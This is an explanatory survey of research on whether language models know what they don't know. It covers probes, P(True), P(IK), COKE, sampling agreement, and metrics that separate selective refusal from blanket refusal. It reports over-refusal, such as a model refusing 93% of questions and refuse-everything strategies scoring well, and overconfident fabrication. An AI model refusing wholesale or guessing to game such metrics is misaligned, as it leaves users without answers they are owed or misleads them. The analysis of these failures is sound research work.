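A probe, like the one in *Inside-Out*, is a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. To build one, a developer runs the model on questions and answers already graded right or wrong, records the hidden states at the last token, and trains the classifier to predict the grade from them. This doesn't change the model's weights, and running the probe takes almost no compute.

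### What transferred and what did not

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) introduced P(True) and P(IK), using pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On lettered multiple-choice questions, the largest models were well calibrated, meaning that options they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. They were no longer well calibrated when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, which suggested that teaching models to decline might be difficult. Asking the model whether a single proposed answer was true or false worked better.

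Judging its own answers was harder for a model than judging answers written by people. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly sat near 50%. Twenty examples improved its calibration much more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped considerably on short answers and less on code and worked mathematics. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

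To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 samples per question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole network, with an extra output, to predict the label. The fine-tuned model estimates its correctness rate on a question in a single pass, without generating an answer.

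They trained one version only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and another on four kinds of task. The table shows each version's AUROC (0.5 is chance) on new questions.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
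| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version trained on trivia could predict which arithmetic problems the model would solve, but it was only a little better than chance on the missing words in LAMBADA. Its calibration transferred worse than its ability to rank questions. Its scores on LAMBADA were uniformly low, so a rule that refused below 50% would have rejected questions the model could answer. On school mathematics, which was new to both versions, the one trained on trivia was mostly underconfident and the one trained on four tasks was overconfident.

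P(IK) did change sensibly when the model was given information that P(IK) had never been trained to use. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of answering correctly. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

### Why the judgement needs graded examples

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) argues that we should not expect prompting alone to make a model judge its own answers accurately. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human writing, not all of it by experts, and most people judge their own accuracy badly on unfamiliar subjects. A model that imitated this text perfectly would reproduce its writers' misplaced confidence.

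Kapoor and colleagues tested the claim on models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. When the models chose among the lettered options of the MMLU exam, the probability of the chosen letter predicted correctness well, especially in stronger models. The researchers then removed the options, so that the models had to write their own answers. Perplexity was then of little use for predicting whether an answer was right, even in the stronger models. P(True) and verbal confidence did somewhat better, but the best untrained model still did far worse than the worst trained one.

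For training, the researchers collected about 20,000 questions from existing datasets, had each model answer them, and used another language model to grade the answers. They compared a probe on frozen hidden states with two versions of LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but beating them on written answers required LoRA. LoRA worked best when the task was phrased as a question about whether the answer was correct. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the simpler methods, and the gains slowed after about 5,000.

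Most of the benefit can disappear if training pulls the model too far from its original predictions. A penalty on this drift reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 29.9% to 10.8%. But it barely improved how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.716).

### The model's knowledge or the question's difficulty

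A classifier that predicts errors well may have learned which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using only trivia questions that exactly one of them answered correctly.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

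Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer itself, but only by about six percentage points, which shows a small amount of self-knowledge.

Kapoor and colleagues found the same mixture with a different method. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so only the question could help predict the grade. The resulting judge was about as good as a probe, but clearly worse than a judge trained on the real answers. Classifiers that used general-purpose sentence embeddings instead of the model's hidden states also roughly matched the probe. Once trained, Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did.

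A judge that mostly measures how hard a question is can help a developer reduce fabrications, because declining hard questions works better than declining at random, and one strong model can judge the answers of others. It gives weaker support to the claim that a model knows what it knows, because it will wrongly decline questions about obscure facts that the model happens to have learned and will miss gaps in the model's knowledge of easy subjects.

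### Training without reference answers

Graded examples cost money in fields where only experts can write the answers. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called COKE, which uses the model's token probabilities as labels instead of graded examples.

1. The model answers each question greedily, and the lowest token probability in the answer serves as its confidence. For the largest city in New Zealand it gives "Auckland" with a confidence of 1.0. For the horse that won the 2013 Grand National its confidence is 0.07.
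2. Questions above a high threshold count as known and those below a low threshold as unknown. The uncertain ones between them are dropped.
3. Each remaining question becomes three prompts: whether the model knows the answer, the question itself, and whether it is sure of the answer it gave. For a known question the targets are "yes", the model's own answer and "sure". For an unknown one they are "no", a refusal and "unsure".
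4. LoRA training changes only the attention layers, since earlier research suggests that facts are stored mainly elsewhere in the network.

If yᵢ is the target for prompt xᵢ, the training loss for a question is

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) + Σ (P(yᵢ | xᵢ) − P(yⱼ | xⱼ))²

The first sum rewards the target responses. The second sum runs over pairs of prompts and penalises the model when its confidence in its position is higher under one prompt than under the other.

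Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 chat models on TriviaQA questions without the answers. Their score averages two shares: of the questions the original model got right, how many the trained model still answers correctly, and of those it got wrong, how many it now declines or gets right. Always answering scores 50 and so does refusing at random, whatever the refusal rate, so anything above 50 reflects better discrimination (or newly correct answers, of which there were few). For the 7-billion-parameter model the results were:

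| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether it is sure | 64.2 | 59.1 | 57.2 |
| Threshold on the lowest token probability | 74.0 | 62.4 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuning with reference answers and refusals | 79.4 | 66.6 | 73.2 |
| COKE | 75.0 | 70.1 | 77.0 |

On trivia, COKE hardly improved on the threshold that had supplied its labels, and fine-tuning on reference answers did better. COKE's advantage was on the two datasets it had not trained on. That advantage only partly held with the 13-billion-parameter model, where COKE beat fine-tuning on reference answers on PopQA but tied with it on Natural Questions.

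The smaller model declined 70% of the trivia questions it had previously got wrong and still answered 26% of them wrongly. It also declined 22% of the questions it had previously got right. The clearest effect was that two differently worded prompts led to the same verdict 92% of the time, compared with 35% for the original model and 46% for a version trained without the second term of the loss.

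Token probabilities worked here, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85, although Kapoor and colleagues found perplexity nearly useless. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of answer, since a name can be reworded in fewer ways than a free answer to an exam question. Like other methods that create labels without reference answers, COKE trains the model to repeat its confident errors. It also trains the model to say it is sure of them.

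### Judging the claims in a long answer

A single score for a whole biography gives little information about which of its statements are false. In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024) split biographies into single claims, checked each claim against evidence, and asked the model that wrote the biography to judge whether the claim was correct. They report Self-Known, the share of supported claims that the model judges correct, and Self-Unknown, the share of unsupported claims that it judges incorrect.

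Tu and colleagues tried three prompts on 183 ChatGPT biographies. The first asked whether a claim was true. The second turned the claim into a question and a proposed answer ("What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?", "American") and asked whether the answer was true. These two gave similar results. The third added the option "none of the above", and the model then stopped judging many supported claims true but still accepted almost all the unsupported claims it had accepted before. Tu and colleagues prefer this version because it shows which claims the model was unsure about. But it would be a worse filter, because it would delete more true statements and catch hardly any more false ones.

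With this third prompt, Self-Known averaged only around 50% even for the strongest models tested, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Unsupported claims became more frequent towards the end of the biographies, while the two rates stayed fairly flat in several models. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages reduced the number of unsupported claims but also lowered Self-Known, possibly because the models rejected accurate statements that they had copied from the passages and did not hold in their weights.

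Tu and colleagues also derive a formula for the share of claims that are true:

factuality = (1 − Self-Unknown) / (2 − Self-Unknown − Self-Known)

The formula follows from assuming that the model approves exactly the same share of its claims as are true. As a result, with Self-Known at 0.8, raising Self-Unknown from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the estimate from 71% to 50%, even though the judge has become better at spotting falsehoods. The estimates closely matched human grading of ChatGPT, but Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula would mislead for an overconfident model.

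### Self-evaluation compared with repeated sampling

The methods differ in what they require.

| Method | Answers generated per question in use | Graded examples for training | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | None | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | 1, plus a short check | None, though a few in the prompt help | Token probabilities |
| Verbal confidence | 1 | None | Text only |
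| P(IK) | None | Many, with repeated samples of each question | Model weights |
| Probe on an answer | 1 | About 1,000 or more | Hidden states |
| Agreement between samples | Usually 5 to 20 | None | Text only |

The evidence on accuracy conflicts. Sampling clearly beat P(True) in the 2024 tests of semantic entropy. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that agreement between samples did better than verbal confidence and perplexity on every dataset, for both models it tested. The gap was widest on questions about tables, where *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.57, barely above chance, for verbal confidence and P(True) with Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.74 to 0.75 for methods that compare several answers.

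Models that reason at length before answering show a different pattern. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured AUROC for three open reasoning models on 17 sets of mostly multiple-choice questions.

| Signal | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
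| Verbal confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Outside mathematics, a single stated confidence was about as informative as agreement among five samples. A simple average of the two signals over two samples was more informative than either signal alone over eight. This is the most useful practical result of the comparison, because each extra sample from a reasoning model requires another long chain of reasoning.

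Reasoning may also make agreement between answers a weaker sign that they are correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on. A high token probability could even point to a correct answer without reasoning and to an error with it. A threshold set in one mode may therefore favor wrong answers in the other.

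Most of these signals work poorly on hard questions. On 50 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement, verbal confidence and P(True) had rank correlations with correctness of only 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini. With so few questions, the differences between the three are too small to show which is best. On competition mathematics, the model stated a usable confidence in 3 of 50 cases.

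A trained judge can also look well calibrated when the model's own decisions to answer are overconfident. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared three measures of whether Qwen3-32B knows an answer: a P(IK) probe, a separate model that reads the reasoning, and the share of samples in which Qwen chose to answer instead of refusing. All three ranked questions well, with AUROCs above 0.91. The separate model looked almost perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.039, while the sampled refusals had an error of 0.122 and showed that Qwen was overconfident. Qwen's decisions to answer did not make full use of the information available for good refusals.

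### When the judge shares the mistake

The main objection to self-evaluation is that it is circular. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer and then confirm it when asked. More careful prompting cannot fix this, because the model lacks the correct fact.

Tan and colleagues, who found that semantic entropy fails completely on repeated errors, also tested P(True) and probes on the same questions. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 when a model's wrong answers varied between samples, and 0.53 to 0.75 when the model gave the same wrong answer every time. On these repeated errors, probes reached 0.75 to 0.86 when tested on the kind of question they were trained on, and 0.69 to 0.79 on a different kind. The objection is right that self-evaluation gets worse on the errors that matter most, but it is too strong as a general rule, because self-evaluation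 still gives some information about those errors, while agreement between samples gives none.

Models that judge other models' answers have the same limitation. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an evaluation in which language models judging without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on questions the models could answer correctly themselves.

The usual argument for asking a model to judge its own answers is that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) provides good evidence that this is true for facts. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. After each pass, they tested whether a model could state the fact and whether it could tell the true version from a false one. Models in every family could recognise a fact before they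 could recall it. Recognition also survived later training on unrelated facts better than recall did.

Current commercial models show the same gap. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When given scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, then out of 100 answers it would keep 40 of the 50 correct ones and 6 of the 50 wrong ones, raising the accuracy of the answers it gave from 50% to 87%.

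The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". The experimenters supplied the false scores, and Kadavath and colleagues had found that models have more trouble rejecting their own errors than those of smaller models. Davidson and colleagues also found that recognition fails badly when a new answer replaces an old one. Models trained on the new answer stated it but still accepted both as true. Real facts often change this way, usually without any text that declares the old version false. More reasoning did not close the gap between recognition and recall, and it made OpenAI's models more willing to accept both true and false statements.

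Models don't always benefit much from checking their own answers, even when checking is easier than answering. Checking a completed sudoku takes far less work than solving one, but *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that only the largest models tested, with around 70 billion parameters, gained much from checking their own solutions to small puzzles.

A second model can judge repeated errors better than the model that made them. Tan and colleagues tested this on the repeated errors of Qwen2.5-7B. A probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B reached an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen's own hidden states. But different models' errors are not fully independent. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each judged or recalled more than 90% of stock-market closing prices correctly, but they got the same questions wrong more than twice as often as chance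 would predict.

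## Telling fewer fabrications from more refusals

A model that refuses more questions will fabricate less, even if it chooses which ones to refuse at random. To find out whether training also made it better at identifying the questions it would get wrong, a developer has to check how its number of correct answers changed.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Two retrained versions each refuse 400 of the 1,000. One refuses at random, and the other mostly refuses questions that the original got wrong.

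| Version | Right | Wrong | Refused, would have been right | Refused, would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Random refusal | 360 | 240 | 240 | 160 |
| Selective refusal | 540 | 60 | 60 | 340 |

Both versions fabricate less, and they refuse equally often. The version that refuses at random lost 40% of both its right and wrong answers, so it has learned nothing about its own knowledge. The selective version lost 85% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

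The random-refusal baseline is how a trained model would score if it refused the same share of questions at random. It equals the shares of right and wrong answers when the model answers everything, each multiplied by the share of questions it now answers. Training has improved discrimination only if the model gives more right answers than this baseline. In the "I don't know" experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, for example, the model answered 58.7% of the questions, so random refusal would have cut its share of right answers from 43% to about 25%. Its actual share was 36%, about 11 percentage points higher.

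Small tests can mislead. With 1,000 questions, random refusal in the worked case leaves about 345 to 375 right answers 95% of the time. With 100 questions, the range is about 31 to 41, so a model that kept 40 right answers instead of the expected 36 might have done so by chance.

The choice of starting accuracy matters too, since fine-tuning can change what a model can answer. If training had raised the model's accuracy from 60% to 70%, random refusal of 400 questions would leave 420 right answers instead of 360. Using 360 as the baseline would then mistake the 60 extra right answers for a benefit of refusing. The safest baseline is the trained model's accuracy when the prompt forbids it to refuse.

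### Moving the cut-off and improving the sorting

A model that sometimes refuses behaves as if it gave each question a doubt score and declined every question above some cut-off. Training or prompting can lower the cut-off, so that the model refuses more, or it can improve the scores. Only better scores make the model better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

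Suppose the doubt scores sort the same 1,000 questions into three groups. The model would get 450 of the 500 least doubtful questions right, 120 of the next 300, and 30 of the last 200. If it refuses only the last group, it gives 570 right answers and 230 wrong ones, so 71% of its answers are right. If it refuses the last two groups, it gives 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 90% are right. The sorting is the same in both cases, so the rise from 71% to 90% comes only from the model being more cautious.

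An accuracy-refusal curve separates the two effects by plotting the share of all questions answered correctly against the share refused. For this model, every curve starts at 60% with no refusals and ends at zero when the model refuses everything. Random refusal gives a straight line between those points. With perfect sorting, the curve stays flat at 60% until the model has refused all 400 questions it would get wrong, then falls. A real model's curve lies between these two and bows upward.

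Changing the cut-off moves the model along its curve, while better discrimination raises the curve. At 40% refused, the straight line is at 36% and the perfect curve is at 60%. The selective version is at 54%, three quarters of the way from the straight line to the perfect curve.

Most studies report a single point instead of a curve. One point is enough to show that a model beats random refusal, but not that one training method sorts better than another if the two refuse at different rates.

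### What the usual measures reward

Many of the numbers in this field come from two tests, SimpleQA and PreciseWikiQA. SimpleQA (Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that two people checked independently. A grading model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. PreciseWikiQA, part of HalluLens (Bang and colleagues, 2025), generates new questions from Wikipedia passages. Bang and colleagues assume that the model was trained on Wikipedia, so they count a wrong answer as a failure of recall rather than a gap in the training data.

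Researchers have combined the three counts into many measures. The table shows eight of them for the worked case and, for comparison, for a model that refuses everything.

| Measure | Answers all | Random refusal | Selective refusal | Refuses all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 60% | 90% | undefined |
| SimpleQA F-score | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
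| Net score | 20 | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| Truthful rate | 60% | 52% | 88% | 40% |
| Reliability score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Honesty score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Truthful Helpfulness Score | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

Accuracy on attempted questions is the number of right answers divided by the number of answers given. It has the advantage that random refusal leaves it unchanged. But it doesn't reflect how many questions the model refused, so a model that answers ten easy questions out of 1,000 can score 100%. It also rises when a model only becomes more cautious, as in the example with three groups.

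The SimpleQA F-score is meant to fix this by taking the harmonic mean of that accuracy and the share of all questions answered correctly. With c for the correct share and r for the refused share, it equals 2c/(2 − r). The score penalises needless refusals, but it also rewards guessing, because one more attempt raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 0.60 therefore gains by answering any question it has more than a 30% chance of getting right, even though most answers near that threshold will be wrong.

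*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses two other measures. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered partially or refused. In the worked case, random refusal lowers this rate from 100% to 38%, partly because the denominator now includes the 240 questions the model knew but refused. Over-refusal therefore makes the rate look better.

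The Omniscience Index, Jackson and colleagues' net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counting as zero. It is reasonable for a user who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one. It fails as a measure of self-knowledge for weak models, because refusing at random moves any score towards zero. A model with 20% right and 80% wrong scores −60, and it can raise that to about −30 by refusing half the questions at random. They point out that a model that refused everything would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested, since only three scored above zero.

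The truthful rate has the same defect. Cheng and colleagues introduced it in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) as the share of questions the model answers correctly plus the share it rightly refuses, meaning those it would have got wrong. If a model would get a fraction p of questions right and refuses a fraction r at random, its truthful rate is p + r(1 − 2p). When p is below one half, more random refusals raise the rate. A model that knows 20% of the answers scores 20% if it always answers and 80% if it always refuses.

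*Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu et al., 2024) defines a reliability score as the share of questions answered times (1 − the share answered wrong), plus the share refused times the share answered right. In the worked case, refusing 200 questions at random raises the score from 0.60 to 0.64.

### Measures that compare a model with its earlier self

The honesty score from *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) depends on which questions the model could answer before training. It is the average of two numbers. The first, the prudence score, is the share of refusals among the originally unknown questions that the trained model still does not answer correctly. The second is one minus the share of originally known questions that the trained model now refuses. Refusing at random gives 0.5 at any refusal rate, including 100%, so this measure passes the test that the truthful rate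 fails.

The honesty score gives too little weight to answers that change during training. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two hypothetical models trained from one that got 50 of 100 questions right. Both end with 30 right answers, but the one with 20 wrong answers gets a higher score (0.800) than the one with 15 (0.794). Under the score's definition, a model could even get a perfect 1 with no right answers, if training made it answer wrongly every question it used to know and refuse every question it didn't. This is a practical problem because fine-tuning can damage what a model knows.

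Zhang and colleagues used average precision in *R-Tuning*. This measure ranks answers by the model's confidence, computes at each right answer the share of answers up to that point that are right, and averages those shares. If the answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92. Average precision measures how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones, but as Zhu and colleagues object, it covers only the questions the model was willing to answer, so a model that answers half the questions correctly and refuses the rest gets the same perfect score as one that answers them all correctly. It also depends on accuracy, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of answers that are right.

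Zhu and colleagues proposed the Truthful Helpfulness Score to replace these measures. They plot a model as a point, with its share of right answers on one axis and its share of wrong answers on the other. The origin, the original model and the trained model form a triangle, and the score is the area of that triangle divided by the largest area possible, which belongs to a model that gets everything right. The area counts as negative if the trained model has a worse ratio of right to wrong answers than the original. If C₁ and W₁ are the original model's right and wrong shares and C₂ and W₂ are the trained model's, the score is

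THS = (C₂W₁ − W₂C₁) / W₁ = C₂ − W₂ × (C₁/W₁)

The geometric score therefore equals the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with each wrong answer weighted by the original ratio of right to wrong. In the worked case that ratio is 600/400, or 1.5. If a model that originally answered everything refuses a random fraction r of questions, its right answers fall from C₁ to C₂ = (1 − r)C₁ and its wrong answers from W₁ to W₂ = (1 − r)W₁. The two terms cancel, so the score is zero at every refusal rate. Selective refusal scores 0.54 − 0.06 × 1.5 = 0.45, and a model that refused all 400 wrong answers and nothing else would score 0.60.

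A positive score does not prove better sorting, because the score also rises when the answers improve. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on an exam from 66.8% to 69.5%. The model scored 0.08 even though it never refused to answer.

The score also changes with the cut-off. The model with three groups scores 0.23 when it refuses the last group and 0.38 when it refuses the last two, although it sorts no better. Scores for different models are not on the same scale, because refusals alone can raise the score to at most C₁, which is 0.9 for a model that starts out 90% right and 0.05 for one that starts out 5% right. The Truthful Helpfulness Score therefore works best for comparing methods that start from the same model, use the same questions, and end with similar refusal rates.

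### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index to stay the same when only the cut-off moves. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if ranking the questions by either probability gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A negative index means that the model tends to refuse the questions it knows.

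Measuring those probabilities directly would take many samples of every question. Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two runs instead.

1. In the first run the model may answer or refuse, and a grading model marks its answers.
2. In the second run a new prompt requires an answer to each question the model refused. This shows which refusals avoided an error and which ones cost a right answer.
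3. Every question now falls into one of four groups: answered or refused, and right or wrong.
4. The calculation treats refusal and error as the visible results of two hidden scores, each following a bell curve. The model refuses when the first score passes a threshold set by its refusal rate, and errs when the second passes a threshold set by its error rate. The program finds the correlation ρ between the hidden scores that makes the four counts most likely, and converts it to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

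The next table applies the index's formula to a model that would get 600 of 1,000 questions right and refuses 400.

| Refusal Index | Right answers kept | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random refusal) | 360 | 240 |
| 0.12 | 379 | 221 |
| 0.52 | 446 | 154 |
| 0.92 (selective refusal) | 540 | 60 |
| 1 | 600 | 0 |

Pan and colleagues found values ranging from 0.12 to 0.52 among 16 models on SimpleQA, so the selective version in the worked case is far better than any of those models.

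The bell-curve assumption is convenient but may not hold. It fitted the data better on average than three alternatives, but two of them did better in roughly a third of the combinations of model and prompt. A more reassuring result came from a direct check, in which the researchers sampled 100 responses to each question, used the frequency of refusal as a doubt score, and measured how well that score separated right from wrong answers. The Refusal Index had a correlation of 0.85 with this result, higher than any of the other measures they compared.

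They tested whether the index depends on the cut-off by running the models with four prompts that ranged from mildly to very cautious. For the five open models with reported stability figures, the standard deviation across prompts divided by the mean averaged 0.09 for the index, 0.19 for accuracy on attempted questions, and 0.22 for the F-score. So the prompts mostly moved these models along their curves, with more cautious prompts making them refuse more without making them much better at choosing what to refuse.

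Gemma 3 12B was an exception, with a spread of 0.23. Its published index of 0.25 lies outside its 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so the index deserves little trust.

The results for five of the models show how far the measures disagree.

| Model | Right | Refused | Accuracy on attempted | F-score | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 58% | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 37% | 0.05 | 0.52 |
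| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 59% | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 14% | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B were right equally often when they answered. Sonnet reached that accuracy by refusing most questions, and it was better at separating the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. But it gave so few right answers that its F-score is a third of Qwen's, and a user who wants answers may reasonably prefer Qwen. The Refusal Index doesn't measure usefulness, so Claude 3.5 Haiku can tie for the top score while answering only 2% of the questions correctly.

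Model family predicted the index better than size or accuracy did. Accuracy on SimpleQA explained only about 24% of the variation. Both Claude models and all the Qwen models except the largest did better than their accuracy would suggest, while every Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 model did worse. Pan and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data and methods. That is plausible, but the comparison has at most four models per family and cannot show which part of the training was responsible. Qwen3-32B had an index of 0.34 whether or not it reasoned before answering.

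The index is also noisier than a plain count of right answers. It needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to reach the same precision, and it ranked models less consistently across eight test settings. Its advantage appeared only after the researchers removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate from every measure. It works only for models that will answer when told to, and it is imprecise for models that almost never refuse. For example, GPT-4.1 refused 6% of the questions, and the 95% interval for its index runs from 0.19 to 0.37.

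### Accuracy and wrong answers in current models

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The prompt tells models that refusing is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident. When the test came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each got 39% of the questions right. Jackson and colleagues also measured their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining questions that a model answered wrongly, which were 64% for Grok and 81% for GPT-5. This means Grok gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. If GPT-5 had refused more questions at random, it would have lost right answers too, so random refusal can't explain the difference.

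The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those from the previous version. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the model with the most right answers on the new version does not have the lowest hallucination rate.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads on accuracy with 79% and on net score with 67. The gap between the two means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it answered wrongly out of those it did not get right, is therefore about 57%, though rounding could put it anywhere from 51% to 63%.

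Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. Voss describes the 4.2% as the rate of hallucination on factual questions, but it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that Carbon did not get right. Since Carbon got at least 45% right, it answered at most about 2.3% of all questions wrongly.

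Leaving partial answers aside, at least 95% of the answers Carbon gave were right. If it had refused questions at random, it would have been right about as often on the full set. Fable, the most accurate model on the list, could have been right on at most about 88% of the full set, because it answered 12% of the questions wrongly. So Carbon must be refusing selectively, unless it knows much more than Fable does. We can't tell how well it chooses which questions to refuse without a second run that makes it answer them.

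A low hallucination rate doesn't support that conclusion without an accuracy figure. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current test, at 8%. On an older version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model that knows very little can reach such a rate by refusing nearly everything. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so a model that refused every question would still earn the full 5%.

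## Fine-tuning a model to decline questions it got wrong

The most direct way to use an estimate of what a model knows is to turn it into training data. In refusal-aware tuning, developers fine-tune a model on questions it has already attempted, training it to answer the ones it got right and to refuse or express doubt on the ones it got wrong. Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, R-Tuning, in 2023. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses R-Tuning in its experiments because many others had adopted it. Later versions change how the questions are labeled, what the model learns to write, or the training loss.

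### One question, from samples to loss

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) illustrate the method with a question about the dwarf who is a main character in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the correct answer is Gimli.

1. The model answers ten times. Three answers are right and seven are wrong (one names Thorin Oakenshield), so the correctness rate is 0.3.
2. The developer compares this rate with the known threshold. A threshold of 0.1 makes the question known, and a threshold of 1.0 makes it unknown.
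3. A known question gets an answer as its target. An unknown one gets a refusal, such as an apology for not being able to answer.
4. The developer trains the model on the question and target with the ordinary fine-tuning loss. For a question x and a target y of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the model gives the three tokens of a short refusal probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss is (2.30 + 0.69 + 0.11)/3 ≈ 1.03. Most of the loss comes from the first token, where the response becomes either an answer or a refusal, and the rest of a fixed refusal is easy to predict.

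Training strengthens whatever helps the model predict whether an answer or a refusal follows a question. That could be an internal sign that the model knows the fact or just a sign that the topic is obscure, because this loss has no term for knowledge.

The same ten samples can lead to opposite lessons. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, count a question as known only if all ten answers are right. *ConfQA* (2025), a study from Meta, checks a single answer, and so does the main version of R-Tuning. For the dwarf question the targets would be:

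| Version | Rule for the label | Target |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | One answer, right or wrong | "Gimli", then "I am sure" or "I am unsure" |
| R-Tuning with entropy | The more uncertain half of all questions is "unsure" | The same, depending on the other questions |
| Yang, "Absolute" | Known if at least 1 of 10 is right | One of the model's own right answers |
| Yang, "Confidence" | The same | A right answer that opens with a phrase of doubt |
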